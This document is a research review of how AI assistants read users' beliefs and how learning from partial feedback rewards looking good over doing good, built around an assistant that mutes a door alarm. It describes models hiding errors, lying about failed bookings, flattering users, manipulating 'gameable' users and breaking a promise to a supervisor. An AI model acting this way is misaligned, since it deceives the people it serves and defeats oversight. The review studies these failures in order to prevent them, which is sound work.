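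The published study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released in or after May 2024 were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6 percent less likely. For beliefs attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that", the drop was 1.6 percent for newer models and 15.5 percent for older ones. The newer models could therefore keep a false belief separate from the facts, but did so much less reliably when the believer was the user.

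In KaBLE, the models were asked about the user, and they corrected users too readily because the facts distorted their answers. This is compatible with the sycophancy experiments, where models were asked about the world and the user's belief distorted their answers. An assistant that has to separate Ana's feeling of safety from the state of her door could make either mistake.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated KaBLE's first-person task with ten open-weight models and 18 phrasings. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 49 points with "I am certain" and 50 with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points higher for false claims.

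Like "see that", "remember that" usually implies that what follows is true. Someone may seem to remember that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but they don't remember it, because it isn't true. Nguyen and Salim count only "yes" as correct, so part of the 50-point gap for "remember" may reflect the verb's meaning. "I believe" has no such implication, so its 28-point gap is clearer evidence of a mistake.

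Nguyen and Salim think the models confuse checking whether a claim is true with reporting whether the user believes it. In 43 percent of a sample of written reasoning texts, the models mainly checked the claim. When the claim was false, they answered correctly after 25 percent of those texts and 76 percent of the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 percent, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37 percent. So the models could often report the user's belief, but by default they tended to judge whether the claim was true.

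This is encouraging, because a single instruction is easy to add. But it could also do harm in an assistant. If Ana says she believes the door is locked when it is actually unbolted, an assistant whose developer told it never to check facts would not warn her. The assistant needs to record her belief and, separately, check the door.

### From beliefs to feelings and wants

These experiments test beliefs and opinions, so they bear only indirectly on "I want to feel safe." Because a belief can be false, the researchers have a correct answer to score against. They would have no such answer for "I want to feel safe" until someone settles whether Ana wants the lock, the feeling or both.

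A small study of ambiguous social situations is closer to this report's subject, because its prompts often describe how someone's behaviour seems to the speaker. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 first-person prompts and 12 third-person prompts about comparable situations. In one, the user says a supervisor has seemed unusually cold and asks, "Am I overthinking this?" In another, a student says a teacher has become distant. Three models answered every prompt, giving 36 responses for each point of view.

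The models developed the speaker's interpretation into a fuller story in 36 percent of first-person responses and 19 percent of third-person ones. In the situations involving teachers, they did so in four of the nine first-person responses and none of the nine third-person ones. They confidently replaced the speaker's interpretation with another in 8 percent of first-person responses and 17 percent of third-person ones. Only nine of the 72 responses left the situation open.

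With so few responses, the difference between 36 and 19 percent could easily be due to chance. One person did all the coding. Yuan and colleagues collected the responses in March 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Still, the study suggests a specific risk. A user who says that a supervisor seems cold is reporting an experience, and a model that goes along with the user's suspicion treats that experience as proof of a world state, the supervisor's actual attitude. The low number of open answers is stronger evidence than the difference between pronouns, and Yuan and colleagues rightly conclude that the problem is broader than agreeing with the user.

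First-person wording can also put the model in someone else's position. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 345 high-stakes dilemmas, with descriptions of characters who had different values. Models usually judged what a character would find acceptable more accurately when the question was in the third person than in the first, and the difference was significant. This fits the idea that an assistant should think about its user as another person would, rather than adopt the user's point of view. But the experiment varied the viewpoint of the question and did not test how models treat users' statements about themselves.

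One prompt in *SyPS* (2026), a test of how wording affects sycophancy, expresses a strong personal want: "I really need you to tell me my view on this is reasonable." The model can satisfy this want just by writing a reassuring reply. Ana's request is harder because the model could make her feel safe without making her safe.

None of the studies described here tests a request like hers directly. A direct test could give a model control of Ana's house and vary the request:

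- "I want to feel safe."
- "I want to be safe."
- "Ana wants to feel safe", when the model knows that Ana is the user.
- "Ben wants to feel safe", when the model knows that Ben is someone else.

Comparing "feel" with "be" would show how much the verb matters. Comparing "I" with "Ana" would isolate the effect of the pronoun, and comparing "Ana" with "Ben" would show whether the model treats its user differently from other people. The test should include one night when the bolt is broken but Ana feels calm, and another when the bolt works but she is frightened. On the second night, a model that aimed only to secure the door would do nothing, while one that aimed to make her feel safe, as she asked, would show her that the bolt had caught.

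## Inferring the value of states from judgements of appearances

Suppose the assistant has correctly worked out that "I" means Ana and that she wants a secure door, not just the feeling of having one (the state reading). It still has to learn how much she values each possible state, but she judges her evenings by what her phone shows. Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of evaluators like her, who compare sequences of events that they see only in part.

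### From observations to the apparent return

The model starts with the true return, G, of each course of events. Here a course of events is one evening, and there are three kinds:

- The door is secure, which is worth 10 to Ana.
- The door is insecure and the alarm sends an alert, which is worth −2.
- The door is insecure and the alarm is muted, which is worth −10.

A muted alarm is worse than an alert because Ana can respond to a warning, for example by wedging a chair under the handle.

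Ana sees an observation, not the return, and her phone is quiet both when the door is secure and when the alarm is muted. When the phone is quiet, she assigns probability 0.8 to the door being secure and 0.2 to the alarm being muted. Lang and colleagues collect such probabilities in a belief matrix, B, which has a row for each observation and a column for each course of events.

| What Ana sees | Secure door | Muted alarm | Alert | How the evening looks to her |
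|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet phone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 |
| Alert | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The last column is the apparent return, G_obs. To get it, multiply the return of each possible evening by the probability Ana gives it, then add along the row. Her choices follow the usual comparison formula, but with the apparent return in place of the true one:

P(A preferred to C) = sigmoid(β × (G_obs(A) − G_obs(C))).

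With β = 0.1, Ana would prefer a quiet evening to one with an alert about 69 percent of the time.

Ordinary preference learning ignores B and treats Ana's choices as if she had seen everything. The returns that fit her choices are 6 for a secure door, 6 for a muted alarm and −2 for an alert, up to an additive constant. Ana valued a quiet phone because she thought the door was probably secure, and training wrongly assigns that value to the muted alarm.

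Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, ordinary training favours whichever policy has the highest average apparent return. They write this average as J_obs and the average true return as J. The proof assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, though several states may share one. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

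### Why muting looks better than repairing

The assistant can call a locksmith, whose repair succeeds 70 percent of the time. If it fails, the alert continues. The assistant can also mute the alarm or do nothing.

| What the assistant does | Average apparent return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the lock | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−2) = 3.6 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4 |
| Mutes the alarm | 6 | −10 |
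| Does nothing | −2 | −2 |

Ordinary training would teach the assistant to mute the alarm, although this is the worst thing it could do.

The result depends on how much Ana trusts a quiet phone. Let q be the probability she gives to the door being secure when the phone is quiet. A quiet phone then looks worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which is also the apparent return of muting. The apparent return of repairing is 0.7(20q − 10) + 0.3(−2) = 14q − 7.6. Muting looks better when

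20q − 10 > 14q − 7.6, or q > 0.4.

The locksmith's success rate doesn't affect this threshold, provided it is below 100 percent. Muting guarantees a quiet phone, while a repair leads to either a quiet phone or an alert. Muting therefore looks better whenever a quiet phone looks better than an alert.

It wouldn't help if Ana were more suspicious. If q is below 0.4, a quiet phone looks worse to her than an alert, so doing nothing looks better than either muting or repairing. The repair doesn't look best at any level of trust, because she can't tell a successful repair from a muted alarm.

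In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, suspicion does help. A software agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit that runs on it. The evaluator reads only the log, which shows a message if the installation succeeds and an error if it fails, unless the agent runs the command in a way that hides errors. The penalty is 5 for a visible failure and 5 + r for a hidden one, where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes concealment. An evaluator who sees no message believes with probability p that the agent hid a failure, and so assigns an expected penalty of p(5 + r). Hiding a failure improves the agent's evaluation if p(5 + r) is less than 5. With r = 1, an evaluator who is more than 83 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure removes the incentive to hide it. Ordinary training then finds the best policy, provided the installation is likely enough to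 succeed to be worth trying.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways training on appearances can go wrong, both using the gap between apparent and true return. The overestimation error of an evening is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Either error is set to zero if it would be negative. A muted alarm has an overestimation error of 16, and a secure door with a quiet phone has an underestimation error of 4.

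A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent return. Muting the alarm meets this definition relative to the repair, because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 16 and the apparent return from 3.6 to 6. The definition doesn't require intent, so an assistant can meet it without representing Ana's beliefs.

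A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower than the reference policy's. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through finished work, leaving no time to plan what comes next.

Suppose the assistant can also wake Ana after a successful repair and ask her to try the handle. This removes her doubt, but the lost sleep reduces the value of the evening by 3, to 7. If the repair fails, the assistant lets her sleep. The true and apparent average returns are both 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (−2) = 4.3.

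| Ana's trust in a quiet phone (q) | Do nothing | Repair | Repair and wake Ana | Mute | Looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2 | −4.8 | 4.3 | −6 | Repair and wake Ana |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 2 | Repair and wake Ana |
| 0.8 | −2 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6 | Mute |
| 0.9 | −2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 8 | Mute |
| *True return* | −2 | 6.4 | 4.3 | −10 | *Repair* |

Muting looks best when q is above about 0.72, and waking Ana looks best when q is lower. The plain repair has the highest true return but never looks best.

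Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is general. Suppose a trained policy has the highest possible apparent return but not the highest true return. Compared with any policy that has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average apparent return equals the average true return plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The trained policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so it must have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error, or both. A larger overestimation error together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimation error together with a lower true return is overjustification.

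Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as a bound in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look best only if evaluators' errors favour it over the better policy by at least as much as the return it loses. Muting looks 16 better than it is and the repair looks 2.8 worse, so the errors favour muting by 18.8, which exceeds its true loss of 16.4.

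The two labels cover more than their names suggest. Muting the alarm also counts as overjustification, because if the assistant never secures the door, Ana can't underestimate its work on the door. By the same definition, an assistant that does nothing because Ana distrusts quiet phones is overjustifying, although it has no work to justify.

The theorem assumes that Ana's beliefs stay the same as the assistant changes. If she knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, its average apparent return would equal its average true return. She would know that if the assistant always mutes, a quiet phone means an insecure door. Her trust of 0.8 could be accurate early in training, when the assistant still secures the door on most quiet evenings, and become badly outdated as training makes muting more common.

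Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the world. They set aside cases in which an AI system tells evaluators how things went, such as a financial assistant that reports gains it hasn't made.

### What a learner that knows B can infer

The obvious repair is to give the learner B. It would then know that Ana rates a quiet phone at 6 because she is thinking of a mixture of a secure door and a muted alarm. But it would have one equation for two unknown values. If s is the value of the secure door and m the value of the muted alarm, then

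0.8s + 0.2m = 6.

The true values, 10 and −10, satisfy this equation. Values of 5 for the secure door and 10 for the muted alarm also satisfy it, since 4 + 2 = 6. More comparisons between quiet evenings and alerts can't show which values are right, because both sets predict the same choices.

| Values that fit Ana's feedback | Secure door | Muted alarm | Average return of repairing | Better action |
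|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true values | 10 | −10 | 6.4 | Repair |
| Only the quiet phone matters | 6 | 6 | 3.6 | Mute |
| A muted alarm beats a secure door | 5 | 10 | 2.9 | Mute |

The middle row gives the values of someone who cares about the quiet phone but not the door. The learner can therefore know exactly what Ana believes and still be unable to tell from her feedback whether the state reading is correct.

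Lang and colleagues' ambiguity theorem describes everything that such feedback leaves undetermined, using the *kernel* of B, the set of changes to the returns that average to zero under evaluators' beliefs for every observation. Moving from Ana's true values to 5 and 10 lowers the value of the secure door by 5 and raises the value of the muted alarm by 20. The average change for a quiet phone is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0, and the value for an alert doesn't change, so this change is in the kernel.

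A course of events usually passes through many states, and its return is the sum of their rewards. This rules out the changes in the kernel that no assignment of rewards to states would produce. The remaining changes make up the ambiguity. Two return functions predict the same choices exactly when they differ by one of these changes plus a constant. When the only remaining change is zero, the ambiguity vanishes and the feedback determines the best policy.

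In the house example, one more kind of evening would be enough to determine m. Suppose Ana sometimes comes home late, tries the handle and finds the door secure. She rates those evenings at 10, 4 more than a quiet evening. A learner given B can attribute the difference to her doubt about the door on quiet evenings, so 0.2(s − m) = 4. Since s = 10, m must be −10.

This inference works only if a secure door is worth the same whether or not Ana checks it, which is true on the state reading but not on the perception reading. If feeling the bolt hold were worth an extra 2 to her, she would rate the evenings when she felt it at 12, and the learner would then estimate the value of the muted alarm at −18.

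An assumption can sometimes help where feedback can't. If the designers assume that an insecure door with a muted alarm is no better than an insecure door with an alert, then m is at most −2, so s is at least 8 and the repair is worth at least 5. These bounds are enough for the learner to choose to call the locksmith, even without the exact values. But the assumption has to be true of Ana, and it is false for someone who would rather sleep soundly than know about the bolt.

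Without such assumptions, a learner that takes B into account can do more harm than one that ignores it. Lang and colleagues give an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does.

### Small experiments and small errors

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on two software tasks with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they had chosen. One was the CUDA task. In the other, the agent installs Python and then tries to install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A successful installation produces no message unless the agent turns on a long log, which the evaluator dislikes.

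| Task | Chance of success | What the evaluator believes if the log is silent | Ordinary training | Training that uses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% likely that the agent hid a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% likely that the agent hid a failure | Tries an installation that isn't worth trying | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% likely that the installation succeeded | Skips the installation | Installs with normal logging (best) |
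| NumPy | 50% | 10% likely that the installation succeeded | Installs with the long log | Installs with normal logging (best) |

Ordinary training failed in all four cases, and modeling the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, the feedback didn't distinguish a successful installation with visible errors from one with hidden errors, because both leave the same log. The learner could therefore place a high value on success with hidden errors. The same ambiguity existed when the CUDA installation had a 10 percent chance of success, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. On the NumPy task, the same states appear in enough other sequences of events to remove the ambiguity.

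These experiments show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work with people. The learner received the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of different courses of events, along with the exact belief matrix.

A real learner would have only an estimate of B. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and the error in B is small enough, the resulting error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to it. But the constant of proportionality can be large. In the house example, a learner that uses the evenings when Ana tried the handle values the muted alarm at about −17 if it assumes that she trusts a quiet phone at 0.85 instead of 0.8, and at −6 if it assumes 0.75. It would still choose the repair in either case.

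The errors grow when the evaluator is almost certain. If Ana's trust were 0.99, she would value a quiet evening only 0.2 less than one on which she had checked the door. A learner that assumed 0.98 would infer a value of 0 for the muted alarm, and one that assumed 0.995 would infer −30. Feedback from the evaluators whose trust is easiest to exploit also contains the least information about what they would hate.

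### Beliefs about features

People don't assign probabilities to everything that might have happened. Ana, for example, has no opinion about the order in which the assistant sent its commands. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore replaces beliefs about whole courses of events with beliefs about features, the properties an evaluator cares about. Each course of events has each feature to some degree. Its return is the sum of the features' values, weighted by those degrees. Feedback is a similar sum, weighted by the degrees to which the evaluator *believes* the features are present.

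Lang and Forré give the example of a child who rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If n is the value of non-linear storytelling and l the value of moral lessons, story 2 gives n + l = 1 and story 4 gives 3n + 2l = 4, so n = 2 and l = −1. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how the child would rate any story whose features are known.

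Mistaken beliefs don't necessarily prevent this. In another example, an evaluator rates blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. If the evaluator notices no vulnerabilities in the other blocks, the learner can't tell from the feedback how bad vulnerabilities are, and could even conclude that they are good. Adding a block with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity, even if the evaluator still misses the first one, as long as the learner knows that they missed it.

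For each observation, the evaluator's belief is a list of numbers, one for each feature. In general, there is no ambiguity if the true features of every possible course of events can be written as a weighted sum of these lists. To meet this condition, evaluators must sometimes recognise each kind of problem that can occur, although they needn't recognise it every time.

In the house example, Ana must therefore sometimes discover that her alarm is muted. If she rates one such evening at −10, the learner has the value of the muted alarm directly. It can then solve 0.8s − 2 = 6 to find that the secure door is worth s = 10. This method is also less sensitive to errors about her beliefs than using the evenings when she tried the handle. A learner that assumes a trust of 0.85 or 0.75 now values the secure door at about 8.8 or 11.3, and still values the muted alarm correctly.

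Nobody can write down all the features Ana uses, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement. They define a *belief model* as the features together with their true and believed degrees. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every pair of true returns and feedback that the other can produce. If the designers' model covers Ana's and has no ambiguity, any feature values in it that match her feedback will give the correct returns, even if its features are not the ones she has in mind.

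A drawback of covering is that the covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand that has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and can't always tell how high the hand is. The evaluator cares only about the hand's position relative to the button, so a scene and its mirror image are equally good. A model that treats the sixteen possible scenes separately covers the evaluator's model, and it has no ambiguity if the designers require rotated and mirrored scenes to have equal value. Otherwise, the learner could raise the value of one scene and lower that of its mirror image without changing the feedback.

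### Using a capable model's representations

Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from a large AI model, using its internal activations as features. The activations are the numbers that the model computes as it processes an input. The procedure would have four steps:

1. Give the large model only what Ana saw, such as her phone's log, and record its activations.
2. Find a weighted sum of those activations that predicts her ratings.
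3. Give the large model the full record of an evening, including any command that muted the alarm, and apply the same weights to the new activations.
4. Use the resulting scores to train the assistant.

Ordinary preference learning often gives the reward model the full record from the start, so the model can learn to reward commands to mute the alarm. In Lang and Forré's procedure, the model learns only from the information Ana based her ratings on, and then has to apply what it learned to the full record.

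For this to work, each feature Ana cares about must be a weighted sum of the activations. Lang and Forré cite research in which people's concepts correspond to such sums, including work on sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into interpretable features. This makes the requirement plausible for a capable enough model, although one missing feature could matter a lot.

Matching Ana's beliefs is harder, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of the proposal. When the large model reads a quiet log, its activations have to represent the evening as Ana understands it, including her mistakes. They suggest three ways to achieve this:

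- Use cases in which the information is simply missing, so that the model can't infer more than a person could.
- Tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or fine-tune it to do so.
- Use an earlier version of the model that has roughly the same blind spots as people.

The first approach is the most convincing, but the model and Ana could still draw different conclusions from the same log. If the model's activations represented the door as secure whenever the phone was quiet, her rating of 6 would become the value of a secure door. The second approach might change only what the model writes. Lang and Forré cite evidence that one can sometimes detect a false statement from a model's activations even when the model's output labels it true. The third approach relies on less capable models making the same mistakes as people, but they may well make different ones.

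Lang and Forré present the proposal as preliminary and report no experiments on it. They also have no theorem for a model that covers the evaluator's beliefs only approximately, which is the best designers could expect to build. Their main guarantee assumes that evaluators can state the apparent return as a number. When evaluators give comparisons instead, the guarantee can fail because the total strength of a model's activations varies between inputs.

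### Testing the assumptions

All these results assume that evaluators choose noisily but rationally, by averaging returns over their beliefs. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't do this, but call the assumption optimistic because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as serious. This is a fair defence of the theorem that warns of deceptive inflation and overjustification, but it doesn't support the proposed repair, which uses the same assumption to infer values from choices.

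For example, Ana might say that a quiet phone leaves a 20 percent chance of a muted alarm, but ignore that chance when she compares evenings. She would then value an evening with a quiet phone at 10, the same as an evening when she tried the handle. A learner that used her stated belief would solve 0.8 × 10 + 0.2m = 10 and conclude that a muted alarm is also worth 10. It would mute the alarm because, although it had modeled her beliefs correctly, it had wrongly assumed that she used them when comparing evenings. Her rating of the evening when she discovered the muted alarm would prevent this mistake, because that rating doesn't depend on how she handles doubt.

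The learner also needs information about what evaluators believe, which it generally can't infer from the same choices. Even if a secure door is known to be worth 10, an apparent return of 6 for a quiet phone could mean that evaluators are 80% confident the quiet phone indicates a secure door and value a muted alarm at −10, or that they are 90% confident and value a muted alarm at −30.

Beliefs can also change during data collection. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied evaluators' beliefs about the abilities of the system they are training. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An evaluator who thinks the car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, but training on that preference could be disastrous if the finished system drives badly. In an experiment,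 Dandekar and colleagues used priming to change participants' beliefs about a system's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed significantly.

These were beliefs about what a system can do, not about events the evaluator couldn't see. But if similar priming affects both kinds of belief, a belief matrix estimated from one group of evaluators may not fit another group that read different instructions. Dandekar and colleagues' results also suggest that designers could correct evaluators' beliefs instead of only modeling them. In simulations, the best policies usually came from beliefs close to what the system could achieve after training, and assuming perfect performance was often worse.

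Lang and colleagues also assume a single evaluator whose values don't change. After a burglary on her street, Ana might value a muted alarm at −50 instead of −10. Her evening ratings from before and after the burglary would then give the learner equations with no common solution. The learner might wrongly attribute the difference to a loss of trust in her phone.

In Lang and colleagues' model, the assistant sees everything and only the evaluator's view is limited. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, instead consider a learner that has to estimate hidden states using an imperfect model of how the world changes. They separate two main sources of error in the learned reward, which are having too few comparisons and misjudging the hidden states. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first, so the second can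 dominate once there is plenty of feedback.

Zolnouri and Cayci also bound the error in the learner's beliefs over time, but only if the influence of the starting state fades quickly enough. This requires different starting states to lead to overlapping sets of likely next states. A bolt that stays broken until someone repairs it violates this condition. The condition isn't necessary, so a learner might still track the bolt accurately, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

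Li and colleagues doubt that designers can specify evaluators' beliefs by hand for the open-ended tasks that AI agents now perform. To reduce what goes unseen, they instead use a second AI system, the monitor, which reads the full record of what an agent did and looks for deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward for each deception the verifier confirms. They tested this method with models of four and eight billion parameters on role-playing, search and shopping tasks. On the role-playing task, it reduced deception by 26 percent more than the best alternative. It also worked when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

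In the house, the monitor could read the command that muted the alarm. A penalty of more than 2.4 would make muting look worse than the repair, even at Ana's original trust of 0.8. But penalising deception doesn't teach the assistant what a secure door is worth. If it also had the option to both repair the lock and wake Ana, it would choose that, because it looks worth 4.3 and the repair alone only 3.6. The monitor wouldn't report this, because waking her deceives nobody, and Ana would lose sleep every time a repair succeeded.

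## Ratings given before and after the outcome

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects from people's comparisons of video clips. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

The evaluators saw a flat picture, in which a hand in front of the object looked the same as a hand around it. The developers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This changed what the evaluators saw, so the developers didn't have to model the evaluators' beliefs, an approach Lang and colleagues later proposed. But the fix worked only because someone noticed the trick and a simple visual cue could expose it.

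The robot's evaluators were wrong about something that had already happened. People who rate advice also have to guess what will happen if they follow it. A person gives an immediate rating at the end of an interaction and a hindsight rating after learning the outcome. Training on immediate ratings has produced systems that make their work look better than it is, and some researchers propose using hindsight ratings to fix this.

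### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes language models better at convincing people or at being right. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers had the correct answers to the questions and thorough tests for the programs, so they could compare what people approved with what was right.

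They hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether a response came from a model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained the answering model with one of two reward models. The first was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the second on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

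| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

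Correctness barely changed after training with the first reward model, and evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. They were trying at least as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read, including incorrect ones that passed every test the students thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

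Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program cut off the stories so early that about 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly and can learn little except how to sound correct. The program also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

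Chandna and colleagues reran the setup that used general chatbot preferences, this time with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This undercuts their claim that the original decline was due entirely to the missing text. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

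Their criticism is still convincing. People did make the measured errors, but the error rates are weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads evaluators. They are better evidence of what happens when a reward model has no access to the state it is supposed to score. A reward model that scores arguments about a story without access to the story has the same problem as one that scores Ana's evenings from her phone's message log.

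### When users give the ratings

A model usually has no information about its paid evaluators, but users reveal a lot about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the approval of simulated users to study what it could learn from this information.

They started with a small language model that had already had safety training. They had it talk to users played by other language models, trained it on which conversations earned a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and then repeated the process. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, for example by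 asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made only some of these users "gameable", meaning that they would reward the assistant for encouraging them. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour would not be visible in average results, and the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different after this training from before.

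Williams and colleagues tried to fix the training by using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. A similar filter in Ana's house might catch the message "Your door is locked" and miss "Do you really need to lock up tonight?" Adding safety training data was no more reliable, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

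These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward it. It does show that a model can learn such behaviour even if few users reward it, because it can learn to identify those users and treat them differently.

Some evidence from real conversations supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at chats with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their value judgements or actions. Users gave these chats a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than chats in general. The share was lower when a conversation contained signs, often including expressions of regret, that the distortion had affected someone's judgements or actions. People who had begun to see the consequences seem to have rated the same kind of help less favourably.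 But the researchers counted regret as one of these signs, so some of the difference follows from how they sorted the chats.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

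OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used memory. OpenAI thought each change might have contributed to the sycophancy, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone increased it.

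Users' immediate approval influenced both the training of the update and the decision to release it. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had already given a shorter explanation in its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, a passage Willison quotes in a piece with the same title. OpenAI also promised changes to training and new safeguards for honesty.

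When sycophancy increases, it is still hard to tell which part of training is responsible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational, because it rarely separates the effect of the learned reward from that of the algorithm that optimizes it. The paper traces how people's comparisons produce a biased reward, which then makes the model more agreeable. It proposes finding the model closest to the one that normal training would produce, without letting agreement with users rise. This could have helped with GPT-4o, but it wouldn't help with a muted alarm, since the assistant can mute it without agreeing with anything Ana has said.

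### Whether models learn to follow the grader

A model can earn high ratings by learning habits that people like, without representing the person or program that rates it. Or it may have learned to work out what its grader rates highly and do that, in which case its behaviour would change when its beliefs about the grader changed.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these two preferences.

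Højmark and colleagues needed to give the two authorities opposite preferences. In early trials, they described only one authority's preferences, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that finished its task no matter what might then have been trying to please any of them.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

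| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
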